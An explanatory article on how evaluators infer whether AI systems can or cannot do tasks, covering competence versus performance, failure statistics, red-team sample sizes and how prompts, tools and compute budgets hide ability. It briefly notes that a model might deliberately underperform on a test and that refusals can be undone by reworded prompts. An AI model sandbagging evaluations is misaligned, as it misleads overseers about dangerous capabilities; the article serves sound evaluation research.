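# How to tell whether an AI system can do a task, and how much evidence of inability is enough

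## What it means to say that an AI system can or cannot do a task

Capability evaluation is the part of AI research that studies what AI systems can do. Researchers give a system a task, score the result, and infer from the score what the system could do elsewhere. Regulators, employers and developers act on those inferences. A regulator may need to know whether a system could help someone make a weapon, and an employer may need to know whether it could take over some of the bookkeeping. People often conclude that AI cannot do a task because one system failed a test, but quite often a later system passes the same test.

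Suppose an accountant gives an AI system a small company's books and asks it to prepare the annual tax return. The system deducts the cost of a van in the wrong year, so the tax due is wrong. People draw at least five conclusions from an error like this, each a stronger claim than the one before.

| Claim | What must be true beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|
| This attempt failed. | Only that the accountant marked it correctly and the error is real. |
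| This system fails at the task. | Errors would recur in most attempts by the same system, on these books and on similar ones. |
| This model cannot do the task. | No other instructions, software or computing budget would get a correct return out of the same model. |
| Today's AI cannot do the task. | The same holds for every other model now available, including those the accountant has never used. |
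| AI will never do the task. | Some obstacle will outlast every future change in how developers build and train models. |

One wrong tax return supports the first claim in the table. The other claims need more evidence, and people who say "AI can't do tax returns" seldom make clear which claim they mean.

### Models and systems

People use "model" and "system" interchangeably, so they can easily miss the step from "this system fails" to "this model cannot." A model is the trained network alone, a very large set of numbers fixed in training. It takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, or LLMs. A model cannot open a spreadsheet by itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes, check its work and act over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van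 Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. A system is what a user deals with, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Part of that budget is the token budget, the amount of text the system may process and produce before the test stops it, counted in words or pieces of words called tokens.

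Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. They may reword the prompt, add tools, build a better scaffold, raise the computing budget or train the model further. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. A model generation is one of a developer's successive major releases or, more loosely, the models at the frontier over a period of months to a year.

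A system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which coordination failed at first but play became reasonable once explicit steps for reasoning and verification were added. What counts as "the model" is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture and treat everything else, including the wording of the prompt, as background conditions of the test. On their account, further training makes a different model, but if a very small amount of it brings out the ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. So the accountant who typed one request into a chat window tested one system, and learned rather little about what the same model would do with tax software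 and four times the token limit.

### What a claim about a task has to state

The claim "AI can prepare a company's tax return" is too vague to be true or false. It could refer to the return of a dormant company with one bank account or that of a group with subsidiaries in nine countries, so it must specify the task. It is just as important to specify the conditions, such as whether the system has the current tax rules, bookkeeping software and permission to ask the owner what a purchase was for. A human accountant would probably fail without these too.

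Whether a system can do a task also depends on the standard of quality. A draft that a qualified accountant can correct in twenty minutes is useful, but it doesn't meet the standard of a return she would sign as it stands. Cost alone can change the answer. If the computing and checking cost $3,000 and an accountant charges $800, the system can do the job, but not in a sense that matters to employers. The answer also depends on the success rate, which is the probability that a specified system completes a specified task in one attempt. A 90% success rate is excellent for drafts, but if nobody checks the returns, ten companies in every hundred will file a wrong one.

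A fully specified claim might be that an AI system produces a tax return that a qualified accountant would sign unchanged, 95 times in 100, for under $50 of computing. The system would be given a year of ledgers from a shop with fewer than twenty employees, the current tax rules and two questions to the owner. Somebody could test that claim and find it false. Two people who disagree about whether AI "can do tax returns" may simply be assuming different conditions or standards.

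Even a well-stated claim depends on the choice of test cases. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners give him only Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, so its test cases reflect one such choice, and there is always some gap between what it measures and what its users want to know.

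### Competence and performance

The idea that a failure may conceal an ability predates language models. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky made it part of his field by distinguishing competence from performance. Firestone (2020) explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind a capacity, and performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" and get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their memory and attention are limited, even though they know the grammar. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

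Psychologists apply the distinction by identifying an obstacle that might explain a failure, removing it, and testing again. Babies drop their toys, which might mean they don't understand gravity, but poor control of their hands would explain it equally well. So researchers showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected them to fall. The method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but the reason could be their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this was much stronger evidence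 of inability than a failure to speak. Firestone argues that researchers comparing humans with machines should take the same care, and that they had mostly neglected to do so.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction between competence and performance without the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The paper lists causes that can make a competent model fail. The test may demand an additional skill unrelated to the ability being tested. The model may have too little computation available when it answers. For example, the same model can get a hard mathematics problem wrong with a low limit on "thinking" tokens and right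 with a higher one. One process inside the network may also interfere with another.

LLMs' well-known difficulty with counting the letter r in "strawberry" shows how such a cause works. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that the word may reach the model as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so that the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare the mistake to a perceptual limitation rather than a failure of reasoning. That diagnosis seems right, but the mistake still matters to a user who needs the letters counted. Someone deciding whether to use a system today needs to know about its performance, while competence matters for predicting what the system will do once the obstacle is removed.

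### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin give the most careful definition of the underlying ability. In its short form, a model has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and the term doesn't imply that the model has intentions or a mind. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X. Under the full definition, trying needs to lead reliably to success only under at least one set of background conditions.

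They propose a practical way to test whether a model is trying to do a task, by varying the input. If a model asked for 23 + 34 is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay at 57 when the original question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Similarly, on the tax return, a larger sales figure should change the tax due, but reordering the files should not. Testers set aside the outputs that fail this check and measure how often the model succeeds on the rest, under several different sets of conditions. If they have to set aside nearly everything, the remaining outputs are weak evidence of either ability or inability.

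The "if it tried" clause explains why a refusal is not an inability. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and on this account the training mostly changes how often a model tries, with little effect on what would happen if it did. This is consistent with how easily a cleverly worded prompt, or a little more training, can undo the refusals. But if refusal training were so effective that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech, it would seem natural to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem and point to a fix from the philosophy of human action, which adds the requirement that there be something the model can in practice do that would typically lead to success.

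### Whether a language model's failures show its competence

Some researchers are readier to treat a model's failures as evidence of inability. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that LLMs are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. According to Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, he based this on prompting ChatGPT to say which of two English sentences was better formed. His argument holds only if the wrong answers reflect what the model has learned about English rather than how the question was asked.

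Millière and Rathkopf argue that an LLM can fail at a task it is able to do, because the failure may come from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. They are answering a reasonable objection, which is that nerves can make a student fail at arithmetic she knows, but an LLM presumably has no separate mental faculties that could interfere with its competence in this way. They cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face). Partway through training, such a network already contains a circuit that implements a general method, but answers it memorised earlier still interfere with its results on new problems, so its score does not reflect its ability.

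Hu and Levy tested how the method of questioning affects the result. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a researcher with sufficient access can read those probabilities directly. For example, the researcher can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can instead ask the model about the sentence and score its reply, but this also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions. Hu and Levy compared the direct reading with three styles of question, on six models and four kinds of task. The direct reading generally gave better or similar results, and agreement between the methods tended to weaken as the question moved further from next-word prediction. They conclude that a negative result from such questions is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the linguistic generalisation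 being tested.

So a wrong reply does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The result does not show that LLMs are good theories of human language, and Hu and Levy take no position on that. The models they tested were small or old by present standards, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over analogies that is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs matched or beat average human performance on analogy puzzles made of letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and inferred that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs did badly without a tool for running code. This reply is good because it can be tested. If a model with such a tool still failed,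 Lewis and Mitchell would have the better explanation.

### Lower and upper bounds

A genuine success is enough to establish a lower bound on an AI system's ability, meaning a level the system has reached and may be able to exceed. A failure does not establish an upper bound, or a level the system cannot exceed, without further assumptions.

A model can do a task if, when it tries, it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, and it cannot if no such set exists. A tester can therefore show that a model can do a task by finding one set of conditions that works, but to show that it cannot, she would have to rule out an endless list of prompts, tools and budgets. In practice, she concludes that it cannot by assuming that the test was sound, that the model was trying, that she ran the test enough times, and that her conditions were close to the best available. If any of these assumptions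 is wrong, the result may be a false failure, in which the model has the ability but fails the test. This problem is most serious when the ability is dangerous and someone wants to cite the failure as proof of safety.

Failures are still evidence of inability. Grzankowski and colleagues look for the best explanation of a failure. They count it as evidence against an ability unless an equally good explanation is compatible with the system having that ability, and a single failure is rarely decisive. The risk is that anyone can explain away any failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. The case of Nim suggests that such an explanation deserves weight when it identifies an obstacle that someone could remove. If the system still fails after researchers have removed the likely obstacles, "cannot" is a reasonable working conclusion, though not a proven one.

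A system can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin describe a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers and lucky guesses also produce false passes. Even one genuine success shows only that success is possible, not that the system would succeed 95 times in 100. The reliability required depends on the ability. For hate speech, they note, a single success may be cause for concern, but one correct tax return would not satisfy an accountant.

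## What repeated failure shows about a model's success rate

Suppose the accountant gives the same AI system ten small companies' books and finds a serious error in every return. Ten failures are stronger evidence of inability than one. The simplest way to calculate how much stronger is to treat the attempts as independent trials with the same success rate p.

### The highest success rate that fits a run of failures

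If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability p, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that got half of all returns right would fail ten times in a row about 0.1% of the time, and one that got a tenth of them right would do so 35% of the time. After ten straight failures, the accountant can therefore safely dismiss a success rate of 50%, but not one of 10%.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives the 95% upper limit:

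p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n for more than about 20 attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out in 1983. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a system whose success rate is exactly at the limit would succeed at least once in 100 further attempts.

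| Failures, with no success | 95% upper limit on p | Approximation 3/n | Chance of a success in the next 100 attempts, if p is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 26% |

A system that has gotten ten returns wrong might still get a quarter of returns right. The 26% limit means that a system with a higher success rate would fail ten times in a row less than 5% of the time, not that p has a 95% probability of being below 26%. The same arithmetic applies to flawless results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could still have a failure rate of 13.9%.

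A 1% success rate is useless to an accountant, who would have to find the one good tax return among 99 bad ones. But it matters a great deal when someone can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). An intruder using an AI system to break into a computer network is in this position, because he knows when he has got in.

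Rare events are also the hardest to exclude by testing. Kaur calculates how hard for red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model and each harmful reply counts as a "success". AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none in all 520. To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need 2,995 prompts, or about 300,000 if the rate were one in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

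But a clean result can be quite informative about more common harms. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts with no harmful reply shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

### Testing a claim of inability against a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats inability as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The tester chooses a safety threshold, such as a 1% success rate, and assumes that the system's true rate is at or above it. She rejects that assumption only if the results would be improbable were it true. The test is one-sided because only evidence of a lower rate supports the claim of inability. Much scientific testing instead assumes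 that there is no effect. A tester who starts from that assumption can "confirm" inability by running too few trials to detect the ability.

To show that a system's success rate is below 1%, with the usual 5% risk of error, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success, or 473 if she allows one success. If she stops at 100 attempts, she cannot support that claim, even if every attempt fails.

The statistical power of a test is the probability that it leads to the intended conclusion when that conclusion is true. Suppose a tester runs 299 attempts and concludes that the model's success rate is below 1% only if every attempt fails. If the true rate is 0.1%, she will reach that conclusion about 74% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, she will reach it only 22% of the time, even though it is still correct. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several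 widely cited negative findings had too little power at the thresholds implied by the policy claims that accompanied them. The models may well have lacked the abilities, but the testers had not run enough trials to establish that.

Comparing two models takes even more trials. Kaur estimated the chance that each of eight evaluation suites would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The estimates ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. These figures depend on assumed harm rates, as Kaur acknowledges, and the suites do not all measure the same thing. Setting an upper limit on a single model's harm rate takes fewer prompts, and seven of the eight suites have the 299 needed to test a model against a 1% threshold.

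Testers can save effort by deciding as they go when to stop. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific success rates after each attempt. If the rates are 1% and 0.1%, each failure is about 1.009 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one, and each success is a tenth as probable. The tester multiplies these ratios and stops when the results are, say, twenty times as probable under one rate as under the other. About 330 failures in a row would be enough to stop, and a single success would increase the number of failures needed by about 250.

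When the ability is absent, this method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. *Physical AI* reports a similar reduction, up to 32%, from a sequential test that compares robot control policies over 10 to 50 trials. However, the stopping rule has to be part of the design, because a tester who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every few attempts and stops when she likes the answer will draw false conclusions more than 5% of the time.

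Testing many abilities at once raises the chance of a mistake. If a system has twenty dangerous abilities, succeeds at each at exactly the threshold rate, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error on each, she will on average declare one of them absent by mistake. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of abilities. With twenty abilities and a 1% threshold, this raises the number of failures she needs for each ability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which ranks the results and applies the strictest standard only to the strongest.

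*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. This looks like contrary advice, but it applies to tests with a different starting assumption. The paper is about uplift studies, which measure how much more harm people could do with an AI system's help, and an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no uplift. A stricter standard then makes it harder to report a danger, whereas in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test it makes it harder to report safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant effect, the paper recommends an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the data place the effect within limits the researchers set beforehand.

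### When every attempt shares the same fault

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Ten tax returns prepared through the same chat window share a prompt, a set of tools and a token limit. If one of these makes success impossible, the eleventh return will be wrong for the same reason as the first ten. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a common example. Standard evaluations cap the computing a system may use in every run, and raising the cap changes its measured ability.

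Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. She also thinks that, if the model has the ability, there is a 30% chance that her setup hides it in every run. In 1,000 such cases, she would expect the model to lack the ability in 500 and fail every time. In the other 500 it has the ability, but in 150 of these the setup hides it, so the model fails every time there too. In the remaining 350 it will eventually succeed. After enough failures with no success, the tester can rule out those 350 cases, but she can't tell the 150 from the 500. The probability that the model has the ability is then 150/650, or about 23%.

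The next table shows how the probability falls if we also assume that an able model succeeds in 20% of attempts when nothing hides its ability.

| Failures so far | Probability of ability if the setup cannot hide it | Probability of ability with a 30% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 24% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 23% |

The first 20 failures cause nearly all of the drop in the probability. However many more times the tester runs the same setup, the probability will never fall below 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23.

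The zero-success limit is still correct here for the system, which includes both the model and its setup. In the 150 cases with a hidden ability, the system has a success rate of zero, but it would be a mistake to read that rate as a fact about the model.

Trying a different setup gives far more evidence than repeating the same one. If a second setup has its own 30% chance of hiding the ability, independent of the first, only 45 of the original 500 able models will fail in both, and the probability that a model failing in both is able drops to 45/545, or about 8%. The gain is smaller if the two setups have faults in common. If half the models hidden by the first setup are also hidden by the second, the probability falls only to 13%. A second setup that keeps the first one's token limit may therefore not be different enough.

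The 30% figure is invented, but testers can investigate it. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. If the reference model also fails, the tester has found the fault in her setup. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish how often the procedure succeeds on them. A control can reveal only faults that affect both models, so it would miss a prompt that confuses only the model under test.

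*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The example supports that view if an upper bound has to be certain, since some chance of a shared fault always remains. It also shows that the remaining doubt can be quantified, and that it can be reduced by trying new setups but not by repeating the same one.

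### Repeated attempts at the same task

Attempts can also be partly dependent. If the accountant runs ten attempts on each of ten companies' books, her 100 attempts cover only ten sets of books. One company may have an unusual lease that makes the system fail every time, in which case she learns little more from a second attempt on its books.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 language models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and scored how consistent each model's results were. A model scores 100% if its result on each question is the same all ten times, and 0% if it gets every question right exactly half the time. The average was 83%, so models' results on a given question mostly repeat, though they do vary from run to run.

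Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how similar the results of attempts on the same task are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the accountant's 100 failures, ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 53, which raises the upper limit on the success rate from 3% to about 5.5%. At ρ = 1, the 100 failures count as only ten, and the limit is 26%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the zero-success formula is only a rough method, and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. The AI Security Institute published HiBayES, a tool for this kind of modelling, in May 2025.

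Test reports often leave out the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card, or technical summary, for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad, which suggests that bad responses cluster strongly by prompt.

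It is also easy to miscount trials. A skilled red-teamer may send a model a hundred prompts, basing each on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial, and a second would have to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can also depend on each other when they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session.

Even when a system is tested on separate tasks, results on one kind of case may not carry over to another, as with Kevin's vases. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks in a family can guarantee performance on the whole family. When a system must work in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how different the environments are.

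### Measuring very low success rates step by step

A long task may have a success rate so low that measuring it would take an impractical number of complete attempts. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided such tasks into milestones. For each milestone, they prepared a starting point as if the system had already reached it, then ran the system ten times from there. They combined the results into a limit on the success rate for the whole task. For example, if each of four steps succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts.

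On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task below one in 2,700. They would have needed about 10,000 failures to set a similar limit from complete attempts at the same 97.5% level.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses that record to estimate how many attempts a system could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the system back to the beginning, the record supports a limit of 185 attempts. If the system keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit falls to ten, because the system can retry each step separately without having to get all four right in a row.

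The milestone method saves effort by multiplying the steps' success rates, but the result can be wrong when the steps share a cause of success or failure. In a simple case from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, one hidden factor decides whether every step succeeds. If that factor is present in 10% of deployments, each of two steps succeeds 10% of the time, and so does the whole task, but multiplication predicts 1%. The method can also mislead if the system finds a route that skips a milestone, or if the prepared starting points differ from those it would reach by itself. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the method's estimates vary less than those from complete attempts but are biased. The bias can make a system look less able than it is, and underestimating is the worse error when the ability is dangerous.

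### Success in at least one of several attempts

Many researchers give a system k attempts at each task and count the task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If attempts at a single task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts therefore has a 40% chance of solving the task with ten attempts and a 92% chance with fifty.

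This is a fair measure of what a system can do when someone can easily check the answers. A programmer, for example, can run each version of a program against a set of tests and keep one that passes. The measure is much less fair for tax returns, because an accountant would have to check all ten drafts to find the good one, which could take as much work as preparing the return herself. If she plans to file returns unchecked, she needs to know how often every attempt succeeds. Guessing can also inflate the score. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

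The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with a success rate averaged across tasks can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a system succeeds in 10% of its attempts across a benchmark. If every task has a 10% success rate, the system will solve about 65% of the tasks when it gets ten attempts at each. But if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, it will solve only 10% of them with the same number of attempts.

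Fowler and colleagues, all at the company Martian, extended the idea from several attempts to several models. They first imagined a selector that sends each question to whichever of the 21 models is most likely to answer it correctly. The selector made on average 54% fewer errors than each benchmark's best single model. They then imagined a judge that sees the models' answers and always recognises a correct one. The reduction was 66% with one answer from each model and 82% with ten.

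The first of these figures needed a correction. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a certain question correctly and each tries ten times, the luckiest will typically get about eight right, and a researcher who picks the top scorer will credit it with a success rate near 80%. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this both by estimating how the error would shrink with more attempts per model and by building a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each model's strengths. Without a correction, accuracy would have come out only 1.2% too high on average, but on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it would have been 53.6% instead of 49.1%. They acknowledge that ten attempts per model are few for this kind of extrapolation.

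The more serious objection is that no perfect selector or judge exists. Fowler and colleagues concede that real checkers make mistakes and cost money, which would reduce the gains. Reaching 82% also takes 210 answers to every question, which raises the average cost about 55-fold. Some of the improvement may also reflect lucky guesses rather than ability. With one answer from each of the 21 models, the perfect judge scored 100% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, but 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time.

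The study is still good evidence against inferring "today's AI cannot" from "this model cannot", because different models fail on different questions. On BigCodeBench, 22.5% of the problems had no correct solution among the 210 attempts. This is much stronger evidence of a limit in the models of 2025 than one model's failure would be. However, all 21 models ran with their providers' default settings, and a faulty problem would have made them all fail.

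## How prompts, tools, budgets and faulty tests hide ability

A false failure can come from the way a tester sets up an AI system or from a mistake in the test. Repeating the same setup doesn't reveal either problem, so in the earlier example a 23% chance remained that the system could do the task, no matter how many attempts failed. The tester has to change one part of the setup at a time and see whether the result changes.

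*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as training them with five to twenty times more compute would have.

### Prompts and answer formats

A prompt can cause a failure by leaving out something the tester takes for granted. An accountant who writes "prepare the return" knows that she wants a note on anything doubtful, but the system has to guess. Worked examples can supply what is missing, though they can also mislead the system, for instance if they all end in a refund. To find out whether wording is the problem, the tester writes several prompts that a competent person would read as the same request and compares their success rates. Some include examples, and some tell the system to plan first or divide the work into steps. She should choose the best prompt using returns for one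 set of companies and measure its success rate on another, because it may have scored best on the first set by chance.

Many graders are programs that look for the answer in one exact place and mark it wrong if it appears anywhere else. The same problem can occur when one part of a system has to read another part's output. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes models that operate a computer in two stages: a planner writes instructions, and a second stage carries them out. The planner sometimes left out required fields or put an action outside the block of code where the second stage looked for it, and format errors accounted for a noticeable share of the failures. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports runs that used their whole limit of 8,192 tokens and returned no visible answer.

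The simplest check is to read a sample of the failed answers. If many are blank, or correct but in the wrong place, the success rate is a poor guide to the model's ability. Layout errors still matter in practice, because an accountant can't file a tax return if her filing software rejects its layout.

### Tools and scaffolds

A language model without a calculator has to produce every sum as text, and a tax return contains hundreds of sums. One arithmetic error makes the return wrong even if the model applied every rule correctly. A tester can check for this by supplying the missing tool and running the task again. AISI's list of useful tools includes a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access. If the system now succeeds, the tester learns that the model could plan the work but couldn't do the arithmetic reliably by itself.

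Long tasks can also fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the scaffold keeps no notes, the model then loses the early part of its work and may repeat a search or fail to use what the owner told it. A common remedy is context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier steps with a summary. To test for a weak scaffold, the tester runs the same model in at least one substantially different scaffold.

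A more elaborate scaffold can make a system perform worse. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, a two-stage scaffold used more tokens than a single agent and completed fewer tasks. The paper suggests that the small models it tested were poor planners, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. Still, a system that fails with an elaborate scaffold may succeed with a simpler one, so the tester should try both.

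### Refusals, reasoning and training

Test results often record a refusal as an ordinary failure. The tester can count refusals separately, reword the request, or ask the developer for a version of the model without refusal training. Partial refusals are harder to spot, because a model may attempt the task but leave out the step that its training discourages. To find them, the tester has to read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a system did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how, and that tests of agents depend on so much software that bugs can easily go unnoticed.

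Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and standard versions of the same models on puzzles of increasing size. The standard versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones, and both failed completely on the largest. Switching off reasoning can therefore turn a pass into a failure, though mainly on tasks of medium difficulty.

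Reasoning uses many more tokens, so a fair comparison gives the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model the same total number. Shojaee and colleagues did this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The two versions scored about the same. The reasoning versions did better on problems from a 2024 competition, and their lead was larger on problems from the 2025 one. The researchers could not tell whether reasoning helped more with the newer problems or whether the models had seen fewer of them in training.

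Finally, a model may fail because nobody has trained it on that kind of task. A few hundred worked tax returns might teach it the layout and conventions that an accountancy trainee picks up in a week. The tester can check for this by training the model a little further and testing it again. Quick improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, but if it needs a great deal of training, it has more likely learned something new. If test cases get into the training data, the model may pass without having the ability. AISI's protocol warns against this mistake, which is known as leakage.

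A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, and a better prompt or a larger budget would not necessarily reveal it.

### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that most evaluations report a score at a fixed level of spending. The amounts have often been small. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that about $3 per challenge was common in earlier tests of hacking ability.

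In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published an experiment with far larger budgets, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At that limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so progress on hard tasks gets steadily more expensive. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

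McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues then extended the work beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and for five models on a simulated attack on a company network. The study covers twelve models in total.

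Every model on the five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers in both. In one condition the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. A second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. The next table gives the average gain from extending each benchmark's usual budget, or the highest published budget where these vary.

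| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
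| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because they were measured from a high starting budget. The most generous published tests already allow 7 million tokens or more, and most of the improvement comes before that point. *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the research, reported that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, a gain that a tester who stops at 1 million would miss.

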